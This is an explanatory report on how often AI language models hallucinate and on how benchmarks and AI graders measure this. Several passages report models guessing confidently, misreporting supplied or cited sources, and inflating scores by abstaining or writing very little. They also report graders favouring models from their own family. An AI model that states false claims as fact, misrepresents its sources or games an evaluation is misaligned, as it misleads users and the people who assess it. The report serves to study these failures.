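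Fable's score includes some answers from a different Claude model, used as a "fallback". When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 in June, Opus 4.8 answered 9% of the questions.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra a guess rate of 59%, almost the same as Fable 5.2's. The rate covers only the questions that Astra didn't get right, so its wrong answers make up a smaller share of all questions, between 12% and 20%. This range is calculated from the upper and lower limits on Astra's accuracy. Only Fable 5.2 is more accurate, so Astra's accuracy is at most 79%. Astra is also more accurate than Opus 5.5, which had a net score of 48 and, in the firm's October article on Gemini 4 Carbon, a guess rate of 50%. Those two figures imply an accuracy of about 65% for Opus 5.5.

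The Gemini 4 models guess far less. A model's share of wrong answers can't exceed its guess rate, so Argon was wrong on at most 4% of all questions. But it also left many unanswered. Opus 5.5 had the highest net score of any model tested in October, at 48. Since Argon scored lower despite having so few wrong answers, its accuracy must have been about 50% or less. Carbon's guess rate depends on the effort setting. It was 11% at high effort in the October article and is 4% at medium effort on the current results page.

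### General ability is a poor guide

Jackson and colleagues compared net scores with the firm's Intelligence Index, which at the time combined ten tests of reasoning, science, coding and other skills. They found that general ability didn't reliably predict knowledge or a low guess rate. MiniMax M2 and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b did well on the index but badly on AA-Omniscience, because they guessed often. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model from Meta, had a guess rate of 51% and a better net score than Kimi K2 Thinking and Grok 4 Fast, which are both more capable in general.

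Among models whose size is public, larger ones had clearly higher accuracy but didn't consistently have lower guess rates. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B V2 had a better net score than several models that were as large or larger. The ranking changed with the subject. Claude Opus 4.1 led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Grok 4 Fast was sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics.

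The current models show the same split between knowing and guessing. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra rank first and second on the Intelligence Index and have the two highest accuracies on AA-Omniscience. But Gemini 4 Carbon, which scores 60 on the index, has a guess rate of 11%, while Claude Opus 5.5, almost level at 59, has a guess rate of 50%. The comparison is slightly circular, because AA-Omniscience now makes up 15% of the index and the guess rate accounts for a third of that. The 39-point gap in guess rate gives Carbon about two index points over Opus. The two models would still be close without it, so someone choosing between them on general ability alone could not tell how differently they behave when they don't know something.

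### Limits of the test

Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert in the field could answer, and they caution against applying their reliability groupings to question sets of a different difficulty. Fable 5.2's 12% is therefore not an estimate of how often it is wrong about everyday matters, where it presumably knows more of the answers. The way the questions were selected may also slightly favor newer models. Selecting questions by testing them on 2025 models tends to leave the ones those models got wrong, and a later model with different gaps in its knowledge would do better on them even if it knew no more overall.

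Other features of the test could raise or lower the rates. Users seldom invite a model to admit ignorance, as the test's instructions do, so models may guess more in ordinary use. Some of the "errors" on the first version were probably mistakes in the answer key, since the firm had to correct some questions for version 1.1. Jackson and colleagues also acknowledge that GPT-5 wrote and revised all the original questions, which could favour related models. The questions are all in English, and many of the sources come from English-speaking countries, so the results may not apply to other languages.

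A model can also lower its guess rate by abstaining more. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model that can't have stored much specialist knowledge, has the third-lowest rate on the current board, at 8%. The net score partly corrects for this by deducting one point per error, and by that measure Fable 5.2 is well ahead of Gemini 4 Argon. If k points were deducted per error instead, and Argon had the highest accuracy it could have had, about 50% right with 2% wrong, Fable would score 79 − 12k and Argon 50 − 2k. Argon would then lead once the deduction reached about three points per error. Fable is the better choice for someone who checks every answer, but Argon could be safer for a user who will act on answers unchecked, even though it would leave about half of such questions unanswered.

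Finally, the test switches off web search, which would let a model look up many of these facts. Jackson and colleagues argue that memory matters even with search, because a model relies on it to choose what to search for. For example, a model given a software question about "MCP" should search for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software. A model that hasn't learned the abbreviation might search for "Multi Client Persistence" and base its answer on the wrong pages.

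## How often do models misreport sources they were given or found?

A model that receives a document along with a question doesn't have to recall the facts from training. Many AI products therefore search for relevant documents first and add them to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. But the model can still misreport a detail from the document or add one that isn't there. How often these faithfulness errors occur depends heavily on how long the document is and how much detail the answer needs.

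### Summarising a supplied document

The best-known measure comes from Vectara, a company that sells document-search products. Its leaderboard works in three steps:

1. A model receives an article and instructions to summarise it using only the information in the text. The instructions forbid inference and outside knowledge, and they limit the summary to a fifth of the article's length.
2. A classifier called HHEM, which Vectara trained to detect hallucinations, scores the summary's consistency with the article from 0 to 1.
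3. A summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries below that threshold.

Vectara calculates this rate per summary, so a summary with one invented detail can count as much as a summary with ten. The rate excludes articles that a model refuses to summarise, so a model could lower its rate by refusing the difficult ones. To guard against this, Vectara also publishes the share of articles each model summarised, and it left models below 95% out of its main ranking.

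The older version of Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* used 1,000 short documents. Leading models had hallucination rates of about 1 to 2%, too close together for the test to separate them well. In November 2025 Vectara introduced a new set of about 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens (roughly 24,000 words), in ten fields, including law, medicine and finance. Vectara classes about half of the articles as simple, such as a news story about panic attacks, and the rest as complex, such as a technical manual on how the state of certain pins determines how a device starts up.

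Rates were much higher on the new articles. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, fast model, had the lowest rate in the ranking, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had just released as its most capable model, had a rate of 13.6%. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 also had rates above 10%.

The rates were higher because Vectara had mostly retested existing models on harder material, not because the models had become worse. Within the new set, rates also rose with the length and complexity of the article. Longer articles also allow longer summaries with more claims. If each claim independently had a 0.7% chance of being unsupported, going from five claims to 20 would raise the share of summaries with an error from about 3.5% to 13%.

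Vectara points out that many models with strong reasoning did poorly, but it doesn't explain why. One likely reason is that they include more in their summaries and so have more chances to make mistakes. Another is that they make inferences, which the instructions forbid. For example, if a match report lists the goals but not the final score, a model that adds them up and states the score has broken the rule, and the classifier may fail the summary even if the score is right. Vectara's announcement includes no test of either explanation.

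The company also has a commercial interest in the results, since it sells HHEM and a tool that corrects hallucinations, and the announcement ends by recommending both. It keeps the articles private, which stops developers from training on them but also stops outsiders from checking whether the classifier is right. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), written partly at Vectara, proposes a different method, FaithJudge, which uses errors that people have marked in other models' summaries of the same article. Its ratings agree with human ratings notably better than those of existing automated methods do. Small differences between models on the main leaderboard are therefore weak evidence that one is more faithful than another.

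### The FACTS Leaderboard

Google DeepMind's FACTS Leaderboard tests the same models on recall from memory, web search, supplied documents and images. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, December 2025) reports results for 15 models. The overall score is the average of the four test scores, and Gemini 3 Pro had the highest, at 68.8%.

The memory test has 2,104 questions about things that many users look up, such as who played the harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*. The answers are all on Wikipedia, but five open models had failed every question. The search test has 1,884 questions, most of which take several steps, such as finding the earliest film written by the creator of *The Sopranos*. Every model uses the same search engine, so differences in score come from how well the models search and read.

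In the document test, the model receives a text of up to 32,000 tokens and has to write a long answer using only that text. Two AI graders, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, check each answer, and the score averages their results. An answer fails if even one claim lacks support in the document. It also fails if it is too vague to be useful, because otherwise a model could score well by saying almost nothing. For example, a reply that a company "faced challenges in Q3" fails if the user asked for the main reasons its revenue fell.

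The table shows five of the models. On the memory and search tests, the models abstained on almost all the questions they got neither right nor wrong.

| Model | Memory: right | Memory: wrong | Search: right | Search: wrong | Documents: passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76% | 22% | 84% | 12% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% | 35% | 64% | 24% | 74% |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 31% | 78% | 13% | 70% |
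| Grok 4 | 59% | 34% | 75% | 19% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 31% | 55% | 73% | 10% | 62% |

A model's results on one test are a poor guide to its results on the others. Claude Opus 4.5 gave by far the most wrong answers from memory and the fewest with search. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best of the 15 models at staying within a document but had the highest share of wrong search answers in the table. The memory and search tests use different questions, so the gap between their columns doesn't measure how much search helps.

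Reasoning evidently doesn't make every model less faithful to a text, since Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, came first on the document test. But two other reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, passed only 36% and 29% of the time, below the 46% of GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before answering.

Even the best model failed about a quarter of the time on documents, but human raters would probably have rejected fewer of its answers. Cheng and colleagues compared the graders' verdicts with human ratings of 320 answers. The precision and recall they report imply that the human raters rejected 68 answers (21%), Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 75 (23%) and GPT-5 rejected 115 (36%). The human raters agreed with only 33 of Gemini's rejections and 46 of GPT-5's. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often a reader would find an error.

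Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* also raises the concern that Google built the test and that its own model leads it. Google keeps some of the questions private, accepts models from other companies, and uses two graders from different companies because models tend to favour their own output. Still, the four highest document scores went to Gemini models and GPT-5, which belong to the same two families as the graders. The ranking may be right, but a grader from a third company would make it more convincing.

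### Checking the sources that a model cites

Search works very well for short questions with a single answer. Fan, Delsad and colleagues note in *HalluHard* (February 2026) that gpt-5-thinking gets about 95% of SimpleQA right with web search, compared with the 55% OpenAI reported without it. They built HalluHard to be a test that stays difficult when a model can search.

It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. The legal questions come largely from an existing collection that includes bar exam questions. One is about whether a witness at a mechanic's assault trial may testify that the mechanic had talked the night before of visiting his mother 1,000 miles away. GPT-5-mini wrote the research and medical questions from papers and guidelines old enough for the models to have seen them in training. Half of the papers have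 more than 1,000 citations and half have between 5 and 30. The programming questions cover Python, R and the less common languages Scala and Elixir.

Each conversation has three turns. The tested model answers an opening question and then two follow-up questions. Another language model writes each follow-up after reading the conversation so far. Every question comes with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims. The tested model receives the whole conversation each time, including its own earlier answers.

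For law, research and medicine, Fan and colleagues used 100 of the opening questions in each field and checked up to five randomly chosen claims per answer, or at most 1,500 claims per field for each model. The checking works as follows:

1. A language model extracts claims that come with a citation.
2. For each sampled claim, the software searches the web in up to five rounds. In each round it typically opens up to two web pages and one PDF.
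3. It selects the passages most relevant to the claim, up to about 1,500 words in total.
4. An AI grader, GPT-5-mini, decides whether the source exists as cited and whether it supports what the tested model says about it. If it can't decide, the claim goes to a model that can do its own web searches.

The claim counts as a hallucination if it fails either part of the last step. Opening the full text matters because the short excerpts that a search engine shows often leave out the table or footnote needed to check the claim. An earlier checker, SAFE, read only these excerpts.

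Programming answers seldom cite sources, so HalluHard's grader checks the whole answer for invented packages, imports and functions. For example, a model might call `pandas.read_jsonl`, which doesn't exist in the Python library pandas. An answer fails if it contains even one invention. HalluHard's programming figures are therefore the percentage of answers that fail, while its other figures are the percentage of claims that fail, and its averages mix the two.

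Fan and colleagues tested two models both with and without web search:

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, no search | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, with search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

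Search halved the average rate for Opus 4.5 and lowered GPT-5.2's by more than a quarter. The rates fell most in research and medicine, but rose slightly for GPT-5.2 on law and for Opus 4.5 on programming. Gemini 3 Pro, which Fan and colleagues tested only without search, averaged 62%, and the very small GPT-5-nano averaged 85%.

These rates are high partly because the test is strict. For legal questions, the grader is told to reject a citation if any detail is wrong, such as the year or page number, and to reject a claim if the source supports only part of it. A true statement about the law with a slightly wrong citation therefore counts as a hallucination. That is reasonable for a lawyer who will file the citation in court, but it means Opus 4.5's 30% isn't the share of its statements that are false.

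### Real sources that don't support the claim

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues report separately how often the source and the content failed. A claim counts as a hallucination if either fails, so subtracting the source failures from the total hallucinations leaves the claims that cite a real source that doesn't support them.

| Research questions | Source wrong or nonexistent | Real source, claim unsupported | Supported |
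|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, no search | 28% | 47% | 25% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, with search | 6% | 46% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 39% | 45% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 7% | 23% | 70% |

Search removed most of the bad references for both models. It also roughly halved the share of Opus 4.5's claims that misreport a real source, but hardly changed that share for GPT-5.2. With search, the papers GPT-5.2 links to nearly always exist, but about half the time they don't fully support the claim.

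Such errors are hard to notice without reading the source. In one example, a model correctly cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA but said the test covers time-sensitive knowledge, when its questions must have answers that don't change over time. A model can easily learn the paper's title and authors, which appear all over the web, but a detail like this may appear only in the full text.

Fan and colleagues suggest two reasons why search doesn't solve the problem. The tested models couldn't open PDFs from the links they found, and many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, so the models may have cited papers after seeing little more than a summary. Opus 4.5 also cited more encyclopedic pages, while GPT-5.2 more often found research papers, so part of Opus 4.5's advantage may come from citing pages it could read.

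The grader also makes mistakes. Two postgraduate students independently checked more than 120 claims from ten research answers. Where the students agreed, the grader matched them on 97% of decisions about whether a source was real and 88% of decisions about whether it supported the claim. A 12% error rate on the second question could move the figures by several points, but it can't explain the large gap between GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 unless the grader's errors differ greatly between the two models.

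### Errors that carry over into later answers

In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates rose as conversations went on. Fan and colleagues argue that models build on their own earlier mistakes, which remain in the prompt. To test this, they counted how many wrong references from the first answers to research questions reappeared in later answers. GPT-5.2 repeated 34 of 166 (20.5%) without reasoning and 19 of 152 (12.5%) with it. Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256 (3.9%).

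So most wrong references never reappeared, and repetition probably explains only part of the rise. A model can also build on an earlier false claim without repeating the reference, which this count would miss. The later questions may also be harder, because the model that writes them is instructed to be specific. Asking the same follow-up questions in a new conversation would separate these effects.

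In programming conversations, rates fell from turn to turn. These conversations tend to begin with a broad request to build something and then narrow to fixing a single function, which gives the model fewer chances to invent packages. So a long conversation isn't always riskier than a short one, because the risk depends on what the user asks for in later turns.

HalluHard's results on reasoning also differ from those on Vectara's leaderboard. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 46% without reasoning and between 26% and 34% with it, though more effort didn't always lower it. Opus 4.5 stayed at about 45% at every effort setting. Both models made more cited claims when they reasoned more. HalluHard checks at most five claims from each answer, so a longer answer doesn't automatically raise the rate the way it would on a test that fails a whole summary for one error. This gives some support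 to the idea that reasoning models do badly on Vectara's test because they write more.

Fan and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment with 350 short questions to see when models abstain. Some questions were about works that don't exist, such as an invented painting called "Fragments of the Lost Meridian". Others were about real but obscure works, for example the dimensions of a painting by a little-known artist. Models abstained more often on the invented works and guessed more often on the obscure ones. The training data may contain traces of an obscure work, which would give a guess some chance of being right.

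HalluHard uses deliberately difficult questions, and all the models it tested date from 2025. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same company. GPT-5.2 had an average hallucination rate of 59% without reasoning, compared with 72% for GPT-5. The models of late 2026 may well have lower rates.

### Summaries of patient records

Hospitals now use language models to summarise patients' records, which can be too long to read in full. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) summarises an August 2026 preprint in which Bodanki, Capone and colleagues evaluated one such tool, Epic IP Insights, in a seven-hospital health system. They collected 706 summaries from 445 patient encounters.

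An automated detector split each summary into separate claims and checked them. The researchers developed it on 30 summaries and had physicians validate it on another five, which contained 295 claims. They then ran it on the remaining 671 summaries, which contained 40,452 claims. It flagged 11.79% of these claims, or about seven of the 60 in an average summary.

The detector agreed with the physicians on 96.95% of the 295 claims and disagreed on nine. That agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because if 12% of claims were wrong, a detector that approved every claim would agree with physicians about 88% of the time. If the other summaries followed the same pattern, the true rate would be about 9% if all nine disagreements were false alarms, or about 15% if they were all missed errors. Five summaries are also very few to represent seven hospitals.

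Yesil Science describes the flagged claims as fabricated but doesn't explain in its account how the detector defines a hallucination, which could greatly affect how many claims are flagged. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) argues that many evaluations of medical notes wrongly treat clinical inference as invention. For example, if a patient's notes list insulin and high blood sugar but never mention diabetes, a strict checker would flag a summary that says "diabetes", though many doctors would consider it a reasonable reading. The paper cites an earlier evaluation of clinical notes that found hallucination rates of 15 to 35%, depending on the model and the task, and notes that such studies typically applied strict criteria.

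Other medical studies have found much lower rates. *CuraView* (2026), a paper on detecting medical hallucinations, cites work by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians labelled 12,999 sentences and found hallucinations in 1.47% of them. The difference must come from the tools, the records or the definition of an error, because counting by sentence instead of by claim should raise the rate, as a sentence often contains several claims. A low rate can still be dangerous, since Asgari and colleagues classed 44% of the hallucinations as critical.

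These rates don't count what a summary leaves out. Epic's tool used an average of only 5.8% of a patient's available notes, so it could miss an important diagnosis without stating anything false. Its choice of what to report also varied. It generated 385 summaries twice, and only 38% of the pairs had the same meaning. Of the clinicians surveyed, 98% found the tool easy to use, but only 46% were comfortable relying on it with little checking.

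*CuraView* also cites a comparison by Williams and colleagues, in which such documents averaged 2.91 distinct errors when written by a language model and 1.82 when written by physicians.

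## How are long answers checked, and how accurate is the checking?

The software that checked Epic's patient summaries had to judge about 60 claims per summary, and a chatbot's answer to an open question can contain as many. Testers can't write an answer key for such an answer in advance, because they don't know which facts the model will mention. They start from the finished answer instead:

1. Split the answer into separate claims.
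2. Drop claims that nobody could check, such as opinions, and usually those that are irrelevant to the question.
3. Look up each remaining claim.
4. Label it true, false or unsure.
5. Divide the number of false claims by the number checked, which gives the claim-level rate.

Language models now do most of this work, so the published rate also depends on how often the checker is wrong.

### From FActScore to GPT-5

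Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, asked three systems for biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, split each biography into short statements containing one piece of information, and paid annotators corrected the split. Other annotators then marked each statement as supported by Wikipedia, not supported, or irrelevant. Whole sentences would have been too coarse to mark this way, because about 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information.

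Wikipedia supported 42.5% of InstructGPT's statements, 58.3% of ChatGPT's and 71.5% of those from Perplexity, which used web search. ChatGPT's share fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. The remaining statements include irrelevant ones, so their share isn't quite an error rate. Excluding the irrelevant statements, as later tests usually do, lowers the unsupported share from 42% to about 35% for ChatGPT and from 28.5% to about 15% for Perplexity.

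A statement that Wikipedia doesn't support may still be true. Min and colleagues examined 30 of Perplexity's unsupported statements and found that Wikipedia directly contradicted only 13. Seven others, such as a claim that an actor had donated to charities, were missing from the relevant pages. Five were subjective, and three were annotators' mistakes.

Checking by hand cost $4 per biography, so the researchers also built an automatic version that finds relevant Wikipedia passages and asks a language model whether each statement is true. When ChatGPT checked its own biographies, it judged 90% of the statements true without the passages and 65% with them. People had found support for 58%.

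LongFact, a 2024 test, extended the method beyond biographies with questions about people, places and broad concepts. Its automated checker, SAFE, rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own, for example by replacing "he" with a name. It then drops irrelevant claims and searches the web for evidence on the rest. A later tool, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims, because its developers found that SAFE's relevance check also discarded many of these. *EAVer* (2026) points out that all three tools check claims one at a time, which is expensive and repeats searches. Its method groups related claims and reuses the evidence.

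For the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI used its reasoning model o3 as the grader. First, o3 lists the real-world claims in an answer that are relevant to the question, leaving out fiction and repetition. For example, a sentence calling Barack Obama an American politician and attorney becomes two claims. o3 then receives the claims in batches of ten, along with the question and the full answer, and can run up to three web searches per claim before labelling it true, false or unsure. OpenAI instructs it not to count errors introduced when the claim was extracted. OpenAI doesn't specify whether claims labelled "unsure" are included in the denominator of the error rate.

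OpenAI measured gpt-5-thinking's claim-level error rate at 1% or less on all three sets of questions with web search on, and at 1.1% to 3.7% with it off.

| Model and setting | LongFact, concepts | LongFact, objects | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking, search on | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| gpt-5-thinking, search off | 1.1% | 1.4% | 3.7% |
| o3, search on | 4.5% | 5.1% | 5.7% |
| o3, search off | 5.9% | 7.9% | 24.2% |

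Search helped most on FActScore, probably because its biographies include obscure people. The rates without search are far below the 40% of SimpleQA questions that gpt-5-thinking got wrong. SimpleQA tests hard facts that the model may not have learned. A long answer can leave such facts out, and many of its claims are as easy to get right as Obama's nationality.

The fall from ChatGPT's 42% in 2023 to 3.7% is harder to interpret because, although models have certainly improved, OpenAI also checked claims against the whole web and left out irrelevant claims. The choice of evidence alone can make a large difference. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) scored biographies by several versions of a small Llama model, first against web results and then against each person's Wikipedia article. Switching to Wikipedia lowered the share of claims counted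 as supported by about 20 percentage points for the versions that wrote long answers, and changed their ranking.

They also found that when VeriScore was run twice on the same answers, it extracted the same list of claims from fewer than half of them. A model could also score well by writing very little. One version averaged 0.6 claims per biography and had the highest share of supported claims of the six. A claim-level rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of claims per answer.

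### Do graders agree with people?

OpenAI also used a grader with web access on ChatGPT conversations, and had people independently judge claims that the grader had extracted. OpenAI reports that the grader and the people agreed on 75% of claims. When OpenAI inspected the disagreements, it found that the grader tended to correctly identify more factual errors than the people did, which gave OpenAI confidence in the grader. OpenAI gives no similar figure for the o3 grader used for the table above.

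Disagreement on 25% of claims is high, given that the grader marked only 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims in the ChatGPT conversations as wrong. If the comparison with people had used a similar sample, the grader's flags could explain at most 4.5 points of the disagreement. People would have had to flag at least another 20.5% of the claims, which is hard to reconcile with the grader finding more errors than they did. So the sample probably contained many more doubtful claims, or people could also answer "unsure". Either way, the 75% agreement rate doesn't show how often the grader is wrong on ordinary conversations.

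That figure isn't unusually low, though, because people also disagree with each other. Two members of Amatya and colleagues' team independently labelled 300 claims and agreed on 78% of them. VeriScore gave the same verdict on 84% of the claims they agreed on. Of the claims it accepted, 97% were supported, but only 65% of those it rejected were unsupported. These figures imply that it rejected about 94% of the unsupported claims and about 20% of the supported ones.

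*Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) also gives good evidence for OpenAI's view that people miss errors. Medical professionals, medical students, AI researchers and GPT-5 looked for errors in 541 chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. Medical experts and fact-checkers then reviewed the passages on which the human annotators disagreed with each other or with GPT-5. A typical human annotator had found only about 20% of the errors that the reviewers confirmed. GPT-5 had found 71% of those confirmed by the experts and 80% of those confirmed by the fact-checkers, and about 90% of its flags were correct.

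The comparison somewhat favours GPT-5. Its flags partly determined which passages the reviewers saw, and errors that everyone missed could not count against it. The reviewers also read its comments, which may have influenced them. New runs of GPT-5 did worse but still found far more errors than a single annotator.

The choice of human standard matters even more. The first-pass annotators unanimously found an error in only six passages. If Cecil and Freedman had used only the unanimous verdicts as their answer key, 98% of GPT-5's flags would have looked like false alarms. Low agreement with people who have read an answer once is therefore weak evidence against a grader. But a grader that finds more errors than they do can still miss many.

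### A test with a known answer

Martin Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH in Stockholm, avoided the problem of unreliable human checkers by asking models about himself. In *MonperrusBench* (2026), he gave each model the prompt "biography of Martin Monperrus" and checked the answers against his own life. He reports testing 29 models, though his results table lists 33.

Thirteen of the listed models made no errors, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini 3 Pro made four, Grok 4 made nine and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b made at least ten. The errors included the wrong doctoral supervisor, a research post at McGill University and an interest in photography. The counts come from a single prompt about one person, so small differences mean little. Length also matters, because the longest biography, by gpt-oss-20b, was about eight times as long as the shortest, by GPT-5-nano,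 which made no errors.

Monperrus then tested five AI graders against his own verdicts:

| Grader | Flags that were right | Known errors found |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 72% | 92% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 88% |

This was easier than ordinary fact-checking because each grader received a list of the false facts Monperrus had found across all the biographies and only had to pick out the ones that appeared in a given text. About a third of GPT-5.2's flags were still wrong. Gemini 3 Pro was good at matching text to the list of known errors, but the test didn't measure whether it could have found those errors itself. Its own biography of Monperrus contained four.

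### Subtle errors and family favourites

Newer graders still miss errors that are hard to spot. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6 Sol on answers that human annotators had labelled. When the answers were based on a supplied document, it caught 95% of those with an obvious error but 78% of those with only subtle ones. They also tested it on news, Wikipedia and story texts in which other researchers had planted contradictions. It found 93% of the contradictions made by adding a sentence, but only 53% of those made by replacing one.

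Grading accuracy also depends on the subject and the instructions. In *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026), GPT graders missed 90.7% of the hallucinations in a set of mental-health chatbot answers, which the paper attributes to a lack of guidance specific to the field. This result is weak evidence of how well the same models would check dates and places in a biography.

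Graders may also favour models related to them. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude graders tended to give higher scores to models from their own family, even after accounting for the quality of the answers, but Llama and Mistral graders did not. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), Awuni, Achenie and colleagues had graders from four families of open models choose between pairs of answers. A grader from the strongest family might prefer that family's answers because they are better, so the researchers compared the support that the same family's answers received from different graders. Each family got more support from its own grader than from the other three, by between 3.4 points for Llama and 8.4 for Google's Gemma.

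Both studies measured which answers graders preferred, not whether they judged facts correctly after a web search. The bias could be smaller when a grader has to find evidence. It also probably doesn't explain GPT-5's advantage in OpenAI's tests, because o3 graded both its own answers and gpt-5-thinking's and found over five times as many errors in its own. A narrow lead for an OpenAI model over a Claude model would be much less convincing if o3 were the only grader.

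### What grader errors do to a low rate

Suppose that a grader checks a large set of claims. Its sensitivity is the share of false claims that it flags as false. Its specificity is the share of true claims that it accepts as true. The measured rate combines the errors it catches with its false alarms:

measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives:

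true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen proposed the formula in 1978 for imperfect medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues apply it to AI graders in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). It works only if the grader does better than chance, meaning that its sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1.

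If a grader with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.97 reports an error rate of 5%, the true rate is (0.05 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.97 − 1), or 2.4%. Out of 1,000 claims, about 24 are false, and the grader catches 21 of them. It also wrongly flags 29 of the 976 true claims, which is more than half of its 50 flags.

The same grader would report a 3% error rate for a model that made no errors. A measured rate below 3% therefore cannot be distinguished from zero, and the formula converts it to a negative number.

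OpenAI measured an error rate of 0.7% for gpt-5-thinking on LongFact, using o3 to check the claims. o3 can't have wrongly rejected 3% of the true claims in that test, because the measured rate would then have been about 3% or more. It must have accepted more than 99% of them (its specificity). But the result doesn't show how many false claims it missed. If it caught only half of them and rejected no true claims, the true error rate was 1.4%.

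A grader that usually agrees with people can still greatly overstate a low error rate. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) reports that a grader agreed with human annotators on 95.3% of answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions. It missed only 0.5% of the wrong answers but rejected 8.5% of the correct ones, typically because they were hedged or incompletely phrased. In that sample, 47% of the answers were wrong, so the false alarms raised the measured error rate only to 51%. For a model with a true error rate of 2%, the same grader would give a rate of about 10%.

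Two graders with the same average accuracy can also give very different estimates of how often a model is wrong. Liu, Xue and colleagues found that GPT-6 Sol and a much cheaper Perplexity model both had a balanced accuracy of about 83% on answers based on supplied documents. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of bad answers a grader flags and the share of sound answers it passes. GPT-6 Sol wrongly flagged 29% of the sound answers and missed 6% of the bad ones, while Perplexity's model wrongly flagged 3% and missed 31%. If 5% of a model's answers contained an error, GPT-6 Sol would flag 32% of all its answers and Perplexity's model 6.5%.

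Grader errors can also make progress look smaller than it is. With the sensitivity of 0.85 and specificity of 0.97 from the earlier example, if the true error rate fell from 4% to 1%, the measured rate would fall from 6.3% to 3.8%. The newer model would make 75% fewer errors, but the published figures would show a reduction of only about 40%.

The correction requires a sample of claims that people have checked carefully, and the sample must be large when the rate is low. Suppose the specificity of 0.97 came from a grader wrongly flagging 6 of 200 claims known to be true. By Lee and colleagues' method, the uncertainty in that figure alone means the corrected rate of 2.4% could be anywhere from zero to about 5%. Narrowing that range to one percentage point either way would take roughly 1,600 true claims.

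The sample should also come from the model under test. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises against using the same correction for different models without justification, because a grader may be more accurate on one model's answers than on another's. Suppose two models each have a true error rate of 4%, and the grader catches 85% of each model's errors. If the grader wrongly flags 3% of the first model's true claims and 5% of the second's, perhaps because the second hedges more, the measured error rates will be 6.3% and 8.2%.

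## What do records of real conversations show?

Researchers chose the questions in most of the tests described so far, often because they were difficult. An estimate of how often ordinary users get false answers has to start from the questions they ask. Chatbot companies hold most records of real conversations and keep them private, so outsiders depend heavily on what the companies publish. OpenAI has published several measurements for ChatGPT.

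### The August 2025 test

For the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI had four models answer prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. A grading model with web access then looked for major and minor factual errors in the answers. OpenAI gives these results with web search on:

| Model | Answers with a major error | Wrong claims | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20.6% | 12.9% | 6.8 |
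| o3 | 22.0% | 12.7% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 11.6% | 9.6% | 5.9 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.8% | 4.5% | 7.2 |

GPT-4o made a major error in about one in five answers, and o3 did no better, although it reasons before answering. The rate was about one in nine for gpt-5-main and one in 21 for gpt-5-thinking.

If every claim was either correct or wrong, GPT-4o's average answer contained about 7.8 claims, one of them wrong. By the same calculation, gpt-5-thinking averaged one wrong claim in every three answers. gpt-5-main had 38% fewer wrong claims per answer than GPT-4o, partly because its answers contained about one fewer claim each and partly because the share of its claims that were wrong was 26% lower.

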